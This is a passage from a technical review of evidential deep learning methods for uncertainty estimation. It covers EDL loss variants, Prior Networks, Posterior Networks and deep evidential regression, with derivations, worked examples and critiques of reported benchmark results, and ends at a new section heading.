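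$$\hat p_k = \frac{\text{softplus}(z_k) + c}{\sum_j \bigl(\text{softplus}(z_j) + c\bigr)}$$

Chen and colleagues consider this formula the essential part of EDL. Unlike softmax, it uses a function that grows more slowly than the exponential and adds a constant to each class's score. Both changes preserve information about the size of the logits, which softmax discards. In their tests, using the formula in place of softmax with standard losses improved OOD detection by more than four points. If they are right, EDL's success at OOD detection comes more from a better output function than from training a second-order distribution.

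### A variational derivation

In *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (May 2026), Tang, Jia and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint about the KL penalty. They argue that it restrains too little because it never applies to the evidence for the correct class. A network can therefore lower its loss by inflating its features and weights, which also makes it produce large amounts of evidence when the input is noise.

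They derive a different penalty from variational inference, a technique for approximating Bayesian calculations that are too hard to do exactly. They treat the class probabilities π as an unobserved quantity with a flat Dirichlet prior. If one could observe e as class counts, Bayes' rule would give the posterior Dir(e + 1). Since one can't, a network estimates e from the input, and training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the label:

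$$\ln P(y \mid x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{Dir}(\alpha)}\bigl[\ln P(y \mid \pi)\bigr] - \text{KL}\bigl[\text{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\text{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\bigr]$$

If the labels are π plus Gaussian noise, the expectation reduces to EDL's expected squared error, including the variance term. The KL divergence covers all the parameters, whereas EDL resets the correct class's parameter. Tang and colleagues multiply the divergence by an adjustable weight β.

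In the ten-class example with the correct class favoured, EDL's penalty is zero and the new penalty is 13.4. Even with β = 0.1, the total loss is 0.042 + 1.342 = 1.38, which is more than the 0.98 for producing no evidence at all. The loss still rewards a few units of evidence for the correct class, but it no longer rewards 40. The method (VI-EDL) also replaces the last layer with one that compares the direction of an image's feature vector with a learned prototype for each class, so that very large features can't produce very large evidence.

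On CIFAR-10, Tang and colleagues report an accuracy of 92.3% and an AUROC of 0.936 against house numbers, compared with 90.1% and 0.909 for Re-EDL. Against CIFAR-100, a harder test, the two methods were almost level, at 0.876 and 0.874. These numbers warrant caution. Their softmax baseline reached only 82.9% with ResNet-18, a standard image network, while Pandey and colleagues got 95% from evidential models using the same network. When Tang and colleagues removed both the new penalty and the prototype layer, accuracy fell to 66.9% and the AUROC against house numbers to 0.333, worse than guessing. The stripped-down method is essentially EDL without a KL penalty, which Chen and colleagues found to be more accurate than standard EDL and better at OOD detection. Such a large disagreement suggests that the results depend heavily on the training setup.

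Tang and colleagues also argue for setting the constant c to 1. They prove an upper bound on VI-EDL's error on new data and show that the bound is lowest at c = 1. But their proof assumes that c is at least 1, and the bound rises with c, so the best value is the smallest they allow. The proof doesn't compare 1 with the smaller values that Chen and colleagues found to work better.

### Ordinary losses at the Dirichlet mean

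Also in May 2026, Hayta and colleagues asked whether averaging a loss over the Dirichlet makes much difference in the first place. The alternative is a plug-in loss, which one computes directly from the Dirichlet mean. To compare the two, they expand the loss ℓ around the mean $\hat p$:

$$\ell(\pi) \approx \ell(\hat p) + \nabla\ell(\hat p)^{\top}(\pi-\hat p) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi-\hat p)^{\top}\nabla^2\ell(\hat p)\,(\pi-\hat p)$$

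The middle term averages to zero over the Dirichlet because the mean of π is $\hat p$. The last term depends on the variances and covariances of the Dirichlet, which all contain the factor 1/(S+1). For smooth losses, the gap between the expected loss and the plug-in loss therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/(S+1) as evidence grows.

For the squared error, the gap is the variance term that R-EDL drops, or 0.0064 in the ten-class example. For cross-entropy, the plug-in loss is the marginal likelihood loss, and the gap is 0.201 − 0.198, or about 0.002. With no evidence, the gaps rise to 0.082 for the squared error and 0.526 for cross-entropy. The result for cross-entropy also requires the mean probability of the labelled class to stay away from zero. When the 40 units support a wrong class, the gap is 0.567, even though the strength is still 50. The two kinds of loss agree on inputs that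 the network classifies confidently and correctly, but can differ on inputs where uncertainty matters most.

Hayta and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice, using the spoken commands mentioned earlier, with 30 words to recognise. With expected cross-entropy and the KL penalty, EDL was 96.9% accurate and the plug-in version 96.8%. With squared error, both versions reached 96.6%. At the 99.9% accuracy target, using vacuity to choose which clips to reject, EDL with cross-entropy classified 81.6% of all clips correctly and the plug-in version 83.6%. This difference is well within the variation between training runs.

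The KL penalty had a much larger effect. Without it, the figure for EDL with expected cross-entropy fell from 81.6% to 47.1%. Adding a KL penalty to a plain softmax network raised its figure from 62.0% to 80.4%. Hayta and colleagues conclude that the penalty, not the averaging over the Dirichlet, makes vacuity useful for finding errors. This is hard to reconcile with their list of model variants, which shows no KL penalty for the plug-in versions, whose vacuity worked just as well.

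Even with the penalty, vacuity did no better than entropy, which also gave 81.6% for EDL with cross-entropy. Both did worse than the plain softmax network with entropy. The experiment involved only familiar words, so it doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that the KL penalty harms OOD detection.

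## Prior Networks and Posterior Networks

EDL computes its loss only on training inputs, so nothing in its objective makes the Dirichlet flat for other kinds of input. A network trained on digits may produce very little evidence or a great deal when given a picture of a shoe. Prior Networks address this by also training on examples of unfamiliar inputs, with a flat Dirichlet as the target. Posterior Networks instead estimate how densely the training data cover the region around an input and derive the strength S from that density, so they don't need such examples.

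### Distributional uncertainty

Malinin and Gales introduced Prior Networks in 2018, the same year as EDL. They split epistemic uncertainty in two. Model uncertainty is doubt about the right weights for the network, and it shrinks as the training set grows. Distributional uncertainty arises when an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Together with aleatoric uncertainty, which they call data uncertainty, this gives a prediction with three layers:

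$$P(y \mid x, D) = \iint \underbrace{P(y \mid \pi)}_{\text{data}}\;\underbrace{p(\pi \mid x, \theta)}_{\text{distributional}}\;\underbrace{p(\theta \mid D)}_{\text{model}}\; d\pi\, d\theta$$

A range of weights θ is plausible given the training data D. For the input x, each setting of θ gives a second-order distribution over first-order distributions π, and each π gives the probabilities of the labels.

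Distributional uncertainty is worth distinguishing from other kinds because it calls for a specific remedy. If a model is unsure because its inputs now come from a new source, its developers should collect training data from that source.

Averaging over all plausible weights is infeasible for a large network, so Malinin and Gales replace $p(\theta \mid D)$ with a single set of trained weights. This removes model uncertainty from the calculation. Ulmer and colleagues point out that it also gives up the estimate of epistemic uncertainty that Bayesian methods get from the weights, though some later methods combine the two approaches. In practice, a Prior Network has two levels, a categorical distribution over classes and a Dirichlet over those categorical distributions, and only the Dirichlet can express uncertainty from lack of knowledge.

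### A sharp target and a flat one

The network itself is an ordinary softmax classifier, read as a Dirichlet with $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$. The novelty is the loss, which compares the predicted Dirichlet with a target Dirichlet:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\Bigl[\text{KL}\bigl[\text{Dir}(\beta^{(y)})\,\|\,\text{Dir}(\alpha)\bigr]\Bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Bigl[\text{KL}\bigl[\text{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\,\|\,\text{Dir}(\alpha)\bigr]\Bigr]$$

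For a training input with label y, the target $\text{Dir}(\beta^{(y)})$ is a sharp peak near the corner for class y. For an OOD input, the target is flat. The designer chooses how sharp the peak is. Malinin and Gales used a target strength of 1,000 for handwritten digits and 100 for CIFAR-10. They gave the wrong classes a small share of the probability because targets exactly in the corner made training difficult. On CIFAR-10, they also added ordinary cross-entropy to the loss.

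For the digits, Malinin and Gales generated OOD images with factor analysis, a simple statistical model of the data. They raised the model's variance so that the samples fell at the edge of the region that real digits occupy. For CIFAR-10, they used the images of CIFAR-100, which show different objects.

With a Dirichlet one can use a further uncertainty score, the differential entropy, which is the entropy of the density over the triangle of first-order distributions:

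$$H[\text{Dir}(\alpha)] = \sum_{k}\ln\Gamma(\alpha_k) - \ln\Gamma(S) - \sum_{k}(\alpha_k - 1)\bigl(\psi(\alpha_k) - \psi(S)\bigr)$$

It is highest for the flat Dirichlet and can be negative. The table gives the AUROC for detecting OOD images, using whichever score worked best for dropout. Omniglot contains characters from many alphabets, LSUN contains photographs of scenes, and Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs of objects.

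| Training data | OOD images | Softmax, entropy | Dropout, best score | Prior Network, entropy | Prior Network, differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Omniglot | 0.988 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.908 | 0.906 | 0.982 | 0.985 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.944 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.887 | 0.892 | 0.943 | 0.946 |

The Prior Network was slightly less accurate than the softmax network, with an error rate of 0.6% against 0.4% on the digits and 8.5% against 8.0% on CIFAR-10. For finding misclassified CIFAR-10 images, the Prior Network had an AUROC of 0.922 and the softmax network 0.924. Both results used the largest predicted probability as the score, which worked best for each network.

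These are large gains in OOD detection, but the last two columns are almost the same. The entropy of the mean, a first-order quantity, detects the OOD images about as well as a score that uses the whole Dirichlet. Unlike the softmax and dropout networks, the Prior Network was trained on OOD images, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the Dirichlet and how much from the additional data.

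Malinin and Gales say the two columns are similar because the classes in these datasets hardly overlap. They tested this with the noisy digits described earlier, on which softmax entropy did little better than guessing. The Prior Network's differential entropy still had an AUROC of 0.998, but the AUROC of its mutual information, which should also measure epistemic uncertainty, fell to 0.223, far worse than guessing. By this measure, the network was apparently more uncertain about noisy digits than about foreign characters.

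### Why overlapping classes need the reverse divergence

A year later, Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, traced this behaviour to the direction of the KL divergence in the loss. The original loss uses the forward KL, which measures how far the target is from the model's Dirichlet and is very large if the model assigns little density where the target has a lot.

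If three classes overlap completely, an input is equally likely to carry any of the three labels. The 2019 version sets the target parameter to 101 for the labelled class and 1 for the others, so the target for such an input is Dir(101,1,1), Dir(1,101,1) or Dir(1,1,101), each a third of the time. Averaged over the labels, the forward KL loss is, up to a constant, the KL divergence from an equal mixture of these three targets to the predicted Dirichlet. The mixture has a peak in every corner of the triangle of class probabilities and almost nothing in the middle, whereas the correct target would have a single peak at the centre.

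A Dirichlet can't have three separate peaks inside the triangle, but it can concentrate density at the corners if its parameters are below 1. Minimising the forward KL in this example gives roughly Dir(0.22, 0.22, 0.22). Its strength is 0.66, whereas the flat Dirichlet used as the target for OOD inputs has a strength of 3.

The reverse KL swaps the two arguments. One then averages the logarithms of the target densities and not the densities themselves. Since the logarithm of a Dirichlet density is linear in its parameters, up to a constant, the average corresponds to another Dirichlet:

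$$\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\text{KL}\bigl[\text{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\text{Dir}(\beta^{(c)})\bigr] = \text{KL}\bigl[\text{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\text{Dir}(\bar\beta)\bigr] + \text{const}, \qquad \bar\beta = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\beta^{(c)}$$

In the example, each averaged parameter is (101 + 1 + 1)/3 = 34.3. The target has a single peak at the centre and a strength of 103, as it should for a familiar but ambiguous input.

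| | Parameters | Strength S | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target for OOD inputs | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.27 | −0.7 |
| Forward KL, overlapping classes | 0.22, 0.22, 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.66 | −4.2 |
| Reverse KL, overlapping classes | 34.3, 34.3, 34.3 | 103 | 0.01 | −3.5 |

The table may explain the odd result on noisy digits. Under forward KL training, an ambiguous digit can have higher mutual information than an OOD input, because its Dirichlet is concentrated near the corners of the simplex for conflicting classes. Its differential entropy is still lower, because the target for OOD inputs is the flat Dirichlet, which has the highest differential entropy of any Dirichlet. This would explain why differential entropy worked in 2018 even though the Dirichlet had the wrong shape.

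Malinin and Gales tested the theory on artificial data with three heavily overlapping classes. With forward KL, mutual information was higher along the boundaries between classes than outside the training data. With reverse KL, mutual information was low throughout the training region and high outside it, while expected entropy was highest where the classes overlapped.

Switching from forward to reverse KL also improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10, forward KL training without the additional cross-entropy term gave an error rate of 14.7%. Reverse KL reduced this to 7.5%, slightly better than softmax at 8.0%, while an ensemble of five networks reached 6.6%. On CIFAR-100, the error rates were 28.1% for reverse KL, 30.4% for softmax and 26.9% for the ensemble. Malinin and Gales report no forward KL results for CIFAR-100 because they found that criterion difficult to train with many classes.

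In OOD detection with mutual information, the reverse KL Prior Network trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.982 for house numbers and 0.957 for both LSUN and Tiny ImageNet. The ensemble's AUROCs were 0.895, 0.932 and 0.903, respectively. As before, only the Prior Network had trained on OOD images.

Choosing the target Dirichlet by hand can also help defend against adversarial attacks. Malinin and Gales trained a Prior Network on adversarial images, with a target that favoured the correct class but was much wider than the target for ordinary images. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed then has to change the predicted class without raising the uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, after 1,000 steps, an attack designed to do this had a joint success rate of 0.25 against the Prior Network and 0.5, the maximum, against the other defences. The improvement was smaller on CIFAR-100, and Malinin and Gales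 caution that they tested only attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

### Pseudo-counts from a density

In *Posterior Network*, Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) raise four objections to Prior Networks. Two concern the OOD training data. In most applications nobody has such data, since unfamiliar inputs are by definition ones that haven't been seen. Even with some examples, no finite collection can represent everything outside the training distribution.

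The other two objections are about the parameters. A Prior Network can output any value on inputs unlike its training data, so its total evidence over all possible inputs may be far larger than the number of training examples. As in the forward KL example, it can also output parameters below 1, which don't correspond to adding observations to a flat Dirichlet. Reverse KL training makes such parameters less likely but doesn't rule them out.

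Their alternative takes the link between Dirichlet parameters and counts literally. A Posterior Network starts from a flat Dirichlet and estimates a count to add for each class, in three steps:

1. An encoder, which can be any standard image network, maps the input x to a short vector z. By default z has six numbers.
2. For each class c, a normalizing flow gives the density $p(z \mid c)$ of that class at z. A normalizing flow starts with a simple density, such as a Gaussian, and passes it through a chain of invertible transformations. The calculation corrects for how much each transformation stretches or squeezes space, so the result still integrates to one.
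3. The network multiplies this density by $N_c$, the number of training examples in class c, and adds 1:

$$\alpha_c = 1 + N_c\, p(z \mid c)$$

The product is a pseudo-count, a number used as if it were a count of observed labels. Suppose there are ten classes with 5,000 training images each. At a point where the density of one class is 0.02, that class gets 5,000 × 0.02 = 100 pseudo-counts. If the other densities are negligible, the Dirichlet is (101, 1, …, 1), and that class has a probability of 101/110 = 0.92. At a point where every density is 0.000001, each class gets 0.005 pseudo-counts. The Dirichlet is then almost flat, with a strength of 10.05 and a probability of 0.1 for every class.

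An ambiguous image could fall where two classes each have a density of 0.02. Each class then gets 100 pseudo-counts and a probability of 101/210 = 0.48, while the strength rises to 210. The output indicates a familiar kind of image that could belong to either class.

Each density integrates to one, so a class with 5,000 training images has a fixed total of 5,000 pseudo-counts spread over the whole space of vectors z. Training raises the density where the training images lie, so the density elsewhere has to fall, even without OOD images in the training set.

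The loss is the expected cross-entropy from EDL with a bonus for high differential entropy:

$$L = \psi(S) - \psi(\alpha_y) - \lambda\, H\bigl[\text{Dir}(\alpha)\bigr]$$

Charpentier and colleagues derive this loss from a general Bayesian rule for updating beliefs, but Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that it has the same optimum as reverse KL training. The experiments use λ = 0.00001, which makes the entropy bonus tiny. In the ten-class example, moving from a flat Dirichlet to (101, 1, …, 1) lowers the expected cross-entropy from 2.829 to 0.086 if the favoured class is correct, and the drop in entropy adds back only 0.0002. The limit on evidence therefore has to come almost entirely from the fixed budget.

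An ablation supports this. Charpentier and colleagues trained on Sensorless Drive, a table of electric motor measurements with 11 classes, and held out two classes as OOD data. The full method detected them with an AUPR of 0.887. Replacing the loss with ordinary cross-entropy lowered the AUPR to 0.826, but removing the flows lowered it to 0.312. Training the flows afterwards on a finished encoder gave 0.718, so the method can be added to an existing classifier, with somewhat worse OOD detection.

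### How Posterior Networks performed

On the motor data, the Posterior Network had an AUPR of 0.887, far above the 0.506 of an ensemble and the 0.381 of a reverse KL Prior Network. Its accuracy was 98.0%, compared with 99.4% for the other two, but a version with a more flexible flow got 99.5% with almost the same AUPR.

The advantage on photographs was less clear. In the main comparison on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD images, the Posterior Network reached an AUPR of 0.777 and the reverse KL Prior Network 0.494. But Charpentier and colleagues had given the Prior Network only random noise as OOD training data, arguing that real OOD data would not be available, and its accuracy was just 64.8%. In another experiment with more training images, a Prior Network trained with CIFAR-100 as OOD data reached an accuracy of 88.2% and an AUPR of 0.734, compared with 90.1% and 0.756 for the Posterior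 Network.

The same experiment included an ensemble, which was 91.3% accurate. Its AUPR for detecting house numbers was 0.751 using the variance of its members' predictions, about level with the Posterior Network. The AUPR was 0.801 using just the largest averaged probability, higher than both of the Posterior Network's scores.

Charpentier and colleagues also tested a cruder kind of faulty input. The networks expected pixel values between 0 and 1, but the researchers gave them images of house numbers with values between 0 and 255. The Posterior Network's AUPR on these images was 0.921, and the ensemble's was 0.244. This mistake is easy to make in a real system, though checking the input's range would also catch it.

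To test gradual shift, they applied 15 kinds of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity and tracked the average strength S. The Posterior Network's strength fell furthest as the corruption got worse, while the other methods' confidence stayed about the same, even where their accuracy dropped.

### One density for many kinds of output

A Posterior Network needs a separate flow for every class and only works for classification. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, remove both limits. Their network, published at a conference in 2022, has a single flow for all the training data. The flow's density, multiplied by a fixed budget, gives the amount of evidence n for an input. A separate output layer gives a prediction χ, which for classification is an ordinary softmax output. The final prediction is a weighted average of χ and a prior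 prediction:

$$\chi^{\text{post}} = \frac{n^{\text{prior}}\chi^{\text{prior}} + n\,\chi}{n^{\text{prior}} + n}$$

With ten classes, the prior prediction is 0.1 for each class and has a weight of 10. Suppose the softmax gives one class a probability of 0.9. If n is 100, the final probability is (1 + 90)/110 = 0.83. If n is 0.05, it is (1 + 0.045)/10.05 = 0.10, so the softmax has almost no influence. The softmax can therefore be overconfident on unusual inputs without making the final prediction overconfident, provided that the flow gives those inputs a small n.

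The same formula works for any outcome whose distribution belongs to the exponential family, which includes the normal distribution for measurements and the Poisson distribution for counts. Each of these distributions has a standard second-order distribution that replaces the Dirichlet, and χ becomes an average of suitable statistics of the outcome. For a normal distribution, these statistics are the value and its square, whose averages determine the mean and variance.

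In one experiment the network predicted how many bicycles people would rent in an hour. It trained on summer data, with the other seasons as OOD inputs. Using a Poisson distribution, it had an AUPR of 0.852 for winter, 0.370 for spring and 0.427 for autumn. An ensemble scored slightly lower, at 0.839, 0.342 and 0.413, but its typical prediction error was smaller, at 48.2 rentals against 51.8. The network's prior prediction is one rental per hour, so its forecast for a completely unfamiliar hour would be close to one. A user would have to check the evidence n to tell that this is a default and not a prediction of low demand.

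Charpentier and colleagues also prove that if the encoder uses ReLU functions and meets some mild conditions, multiplying almost any input by an ever larger number drives the density, and with it the evidence, to zero. By contrast, an ordinary ReLU classifier typically becomes more confident in the same situation. The theorem is consistent with the good results on pixel values of up to 255, but it doesn't cover the more common problem of a photograph of an unknown object with normal pixel values.

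### Do chosen OOD examples generalise?

The second objection to Prior Networks, that no set of examples can represent everything unfamiliar, can be tested. Charpentier and colleagues trained reverse KL Prior Networks on handwritten digits with two kinds of OOD data, random noise and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They then tested the networks on clothing and on Japanese characters, each with normal pixel values and with values of up to 255. The table shows the AUPR for epistemic scores.

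| Method | OOD training data | Clothing | Japanese characters | Clothing, up to 255 | Characters, up to 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network | Noise | 0.722 | 0.538 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| Prior Network | Clothing | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.875 | 0.091 |
| Posterior Network | None | 0.972 | 0.946 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ensemble of ten | None | 0.968 | 0.965 | 0.377 | 0.423 |

Training with clothing as OOD data led to perfect detection of clothing but helped only partly with Japanese characters. The ensemble and the Posterior Network, both trained without OOD data, did much better on the characters.

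The *Natural Posterior Network* experiments show the same pattern on photographs. Charpentier and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 Prior Network with house numbers as the OOD data. Its AUPR was 0.999 for house numbers but 0.596 for celebrity faces, compared with 0.742 for an ensemble and 0.769 for the Natural Posterior Network.

Prior Networks sometimes detect kinds of OOD data they weren't trained on. In Malinin and Gales's experiments, training with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data carried over well to house numbers and LSUN. One plausible reason is that CIFAR-100 is varied and resembles CIFAR-10, so a network must learn a fairly tight boundary around the CIFAR-10 images to separate the two. House numbers all look alike, so a network can learn to spot them without learning much about what CIFAR-10 images have in common.

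But Malinin and Gales also report a bad failure. A network trained on CIFAR-100, with Tiny ImageNet as its OOD data, had an AUROC of 1.000 for detecting LSUN images but only 0.578 for CIFAR-10 images, compared with the ensemble's 0.765. They blame the classifier's limited accuracy and the choice of OOD data, not the loss. They may be right, but users still have to choose OOD data to prepare the network for inputs that nobody has seen yet.

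Shen and colleagues found a further weakness while trying to explain why published results for Prior Networks disagree so much. They trained reverse KL Prior Networks on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, using two standard image networks. OOD detection improved when they removed batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values using the statistics of the current batch of images. Most large image networks include this layer, so a method that works better without it is harder to adopt. The finding also means that poor results for Prior Networks in other comparisons may reflect the architecture as much as the method.

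### Do densities hold up in more dimensions?

Posterior Networks don't require choosing OOD data, but they depend on a density estimate, which becomes harder to work with as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the vectors z for a class of 5,000 images follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. In two dimensions the density at the centre is 0.159, which gives 796 pseudo-counts. The pseudo-count falls to 20 in six dimensions, 0.5 in ten, and less than a billionth in 32, where even the most typical image of the class would get an almost flat Dirichlet. The encoder can compensate by packing each class more tightly, but then S depends on the scale of z as well as on the amount of data. The *Natural Posterior Network* budget is a response to this problem. Charpentier and colleagues increase it with the number of dimensions, because this helped the flow cover larger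 volumes, so the budget is no longer tied directly to the number of training examples.

Charpentier and colleagues tried 2, 6, 10 and 32 dimensions on four datasets, and performance dropped at 32 on all of them, which is consistent with the arithmetic. They recommend using no more dimensions than there are classes. That rule kept z short in their experiments, which had at most 11 classes, but it would allow 100 dimensions on CIFAR-100.

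Keeping z short creates a different risk. The encoder learns to preserve whatever separates the classes and may discard the rest. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects by shape. It would probably miss a change of colour, because z need not encode colour.

Shen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a Posterior Network with a two-dimensional z and plotted the results. The flows worked as intended, with low uncertainty around the training data and high uncertainty elsewhere. But the encoder had placed the OOD images in the same region as the familiar ones, which is known as feature collapse, so the flows couldn't separate them. The experiment shows that a good density estimate is useless when the encoder has already discarded the difference between familiar and OOD images. Shen and colleagues present it as evidence that density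 models struggle even in moderately many dimensions, but it can't show that with only two. The evidence about dimensions comes from the original tests with 32.

They also compared both approaches with belief matching, which trains a Dirichlet with nearly the same loss as a Posterior Network but uses neither OOD data nor densities. Unlike the other methods, belief matching couldn't distinguish the training region from its surroundings on two-dimensional artificial data. The ranking of the methods changed on real images. The table gives the AUROC using differential entropy for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

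| Method | House numbers | Clothing | Tiny ImageNet | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network, reverse KL | 0.776 | 0.827 | 0.774 | 0.813 |
| Posterior Network | 0.955 | 0.906 | 0.868 | 0.978 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 0.670 | 0.606 | 0.546 | 0.697 |
| Belief matching | 0.970 | 0.933 | 0.877 | 0.983 |

With mutual information as the score, the Natural Posterior Network did worse than guessing on all four, with an AUROC of 0.178 for house numbers. The Prior Network's 0.776 on house numbers is far below the 0.982 that Malinin and Gales reported using mutual information, probably because of the sensitivity to architecture.

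On CIFAR-100 the differences mostly disappeared. Averaged over four OOD sets, the AUROC was 0.70 for both the Prior Network and the Posterior Network, 0.68 for belief matching and 0.55 for the Natural Posterior Network. On photographs, neither training on OOD data nor estimating densities gave a consistent advantage over belief matching, which has no special mechanism for unfamiliar inputs.

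## Deep evidential regression

Many networks predict numbers, such as the distance to an object or the energy of a molecule, instead of classes. *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) extended EDL to such targets. As in EDL, one network estimates its own uncertainty in a single forward pass, without OOD training data.

*Deep Evidential Regression* builds on a method that Nix and Weigend introduced in 1994. For each input, a network outputs the mean μ and variance σ² of a normal distribution, and training maximises the likelihood of the true values under that distribution. The variance captures the noise in the target, or aleatoric uncertainty. But like a softmax output, the normal distribution is a first-order distribution, so it doesn't show how much evidence supports the predicted μ and σ².

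### Four outputs for one number

Amini and colleagues add a second-order distribution over μ and σ². The usual choice for a normal distribution is the normal-inverse-gamma, which plays the role that the Dirichlet plays for classes:

$$\mu \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\gamma, \frac{\sigma^2}{\nu}\right), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \Gamma^{-1}(\alpha, \beta)$$

The network outputs its four parameters. The prediction is γ. The parameter ν acts as a count of imaginary observations behind the mean, α does the same for the variance, and β sets the variance's scale. The aleatoric uncertainty is the average value of σ², and the epistemic uncertainty is the variance of μ:

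$$u_{\text{aleatoric}} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha - 1}, \qquad u_{\text{epistemic}} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}$$

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, just as the average of ν measurements has 1/ν the variance of a single measurement.

For the loss, one averages over all the normal distributions that the four parameters allow. The result is a Student-t distribution, which is bell-shaped with heavier tails than a normal distribution:

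$$p(y) = \text{St}\!\left(y;\; \gamma,\; \frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\nu\alpha},\; 2\alpha\right)$$

The three arguments after y are the distribution's centre, squared width and degrees of freedom. More degrees of freedom make the tails lighter. Training minimises −log p(y), the counterpart of EDL's marginal likelihood loss.

EDL also penalises misleading evidence by its KL divergence from a flat Dirichlet. That doesn't carry over, because the divergence from a normal-inverse-gamma with zero evidence is undefined. Amini and colleagues instead multiply the prediction error by the total evidence:

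$$L = -\log p(y) + \lambda\,|y - \gamma|\,(2\nu + \alpha)$$

The penalty is large when a confident network makes a large error and zero when its prediction is exact. When the targets are noisy, however, even the best possible γ misses most of them, so the penalty keeps reducing the evidence.

### The original experiments

Amini and colleagues first fitted the curve y = x³ with added noise. They trained on values of x between −4 and 4 and tested between −6 and 6. The epistemic uncertainty was low in the training range and grew outside it, as it should. This growth depended on the penalty, and as they reduced its weight λ, the uncertainty outside the training range shrank to zero.

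On each of nine small tabular datasets, evidential regression had the best negative log-likelihood or was statistically tied for the best. Its typical errors were close to those of an ensemble of five, while dropout had smaller errors on several datasets.

The larger experiment estimated the depth of every pixel in photographs of indoor scenes, using over 27,000 training images. Evidential regression was about as accurate as an ensemble of five networks, which took 3.7 times as long to run. To test calibration, Amini and colleagues checked how often the true depth fell within the ranges implied by each method's epistemic uncertainty. The calibration error was 0.033 for evidential regression, 0.048 for the ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. Evidential regression's uncertainty rose about as clearly as the other methods' did on photographs of outdoor driving, which the network had never seen.

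### Why the data cannot determine the split

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) argue that the loss can't teach a network to separate the two uncertainties. The network has four outputs, but the Student-t distribution has only three parameters. The outputs ν and β affect the distribution only through β(1+ν)/ν, so a network can change both without changing the likelihood of any observation.

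When α = 2, each row of the table gives a Student-t distribution with the same centre, a squared width of 1 and four degrees of freedom.

| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Penalty per unit of error, before λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.82 | 2.2 |

The total variance is 2 in every row, so data can confirm the total, but no amount of it can identify the correct row. The strength S of a softmax network is undetermined in the same way.

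The negative log-likelihood is identical for all three rows, so a good score on the original tabular benchmarks is evidence only that the total uncertainty is well estimated.

The penalty does favour one row over another, but only because it is lowest when ν is close to zero, whatever the data look like. Meinert and Lavin (2021) had already pointed out in *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* that a network could minimise the full loss by sending ν to zero and adjusting β to compensate. Nearly all the uncertainty would then count as epistemic, even for an input with thousands of similar training examples. In practice, training is numerically unstable near that point and doesn't reach it.

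### The cubic curve with fifty networks

Meinert and colleagues repeated the cubic experiment with 50 networks with different random initial weights. They reproduced the original finding that epistemic uncertainty is high outside the training range. But the aleatoric estimate was badly wrong. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere, while the estimate peaked at only about 0.7.

The width of the Student-t distribution, by contrast, was close to the correct value of 3. They also report that α settled near 2 within the training range. These figures imply that ν was about 0.03 or less and the epistemic standard deviation was above 4. The networks had learned how much the data scatter, but their outputs classed almost all of this scatter as epistemic uncertainty, even in the middle of a range with plenty of training data.

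According to Meinert and colleagues, epistemic uncertainty rises in the right places because of differences in the speed of learning. The penalty lowers ν in proportion to the current error, so ν falls fastest where the network is slow to fit the curve. This effect weakens as the errors shrink, so the first few passes through the data largely determine where ν ends up. Plausibly, the errors start out largest at the steep ends of the cubic curve, and the network extends the low ν it learns there beyond the training range.

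The redundant parameters help by slowing this process. Early in training, when errors are large, a wide Student-t distribution lowers the loss, and reducing ν is one way to widen it. Once the predictions improve, the distribution has to narrow again, which works against a further fall in ν. When Meinert and colleagues added a similar penalty to other likelihoods that didn't contain ν, ν dropped to practically zero, even with a very small λ.

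On this account, the epistemic estimate reflects how hard each region was to learn. That can be useful, but the estimate's numerical value also depends on λ and on the course of training. Meinert and colleagues conclude that only relative changes in the estimate are meaningful and that the method is a heuristic. They still consider the method valuable where cases with high uncertainty are just passed to a human, since the exact number then matters less.

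They also reran the depth experiment with the original code. The epistemic estimate was nearly the same as the width of the Student-t distribution, which is closer to a measure of total scatter. This fits the good calibration result, because the calibration test compares the estimate with the network's actual errors. Those errors include noise, so an estimate of epistemic uncertainty alone should have looked too small. Meinert and colleagues then trained an ordinary network that outputs a mean and a variance. With longer training, its standard deviation became less well calibrated but better at separating indoor from outdoor images. A first-order output can thus show some of the behaviour that seemed to require a second-order one.

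### Attempted repairs

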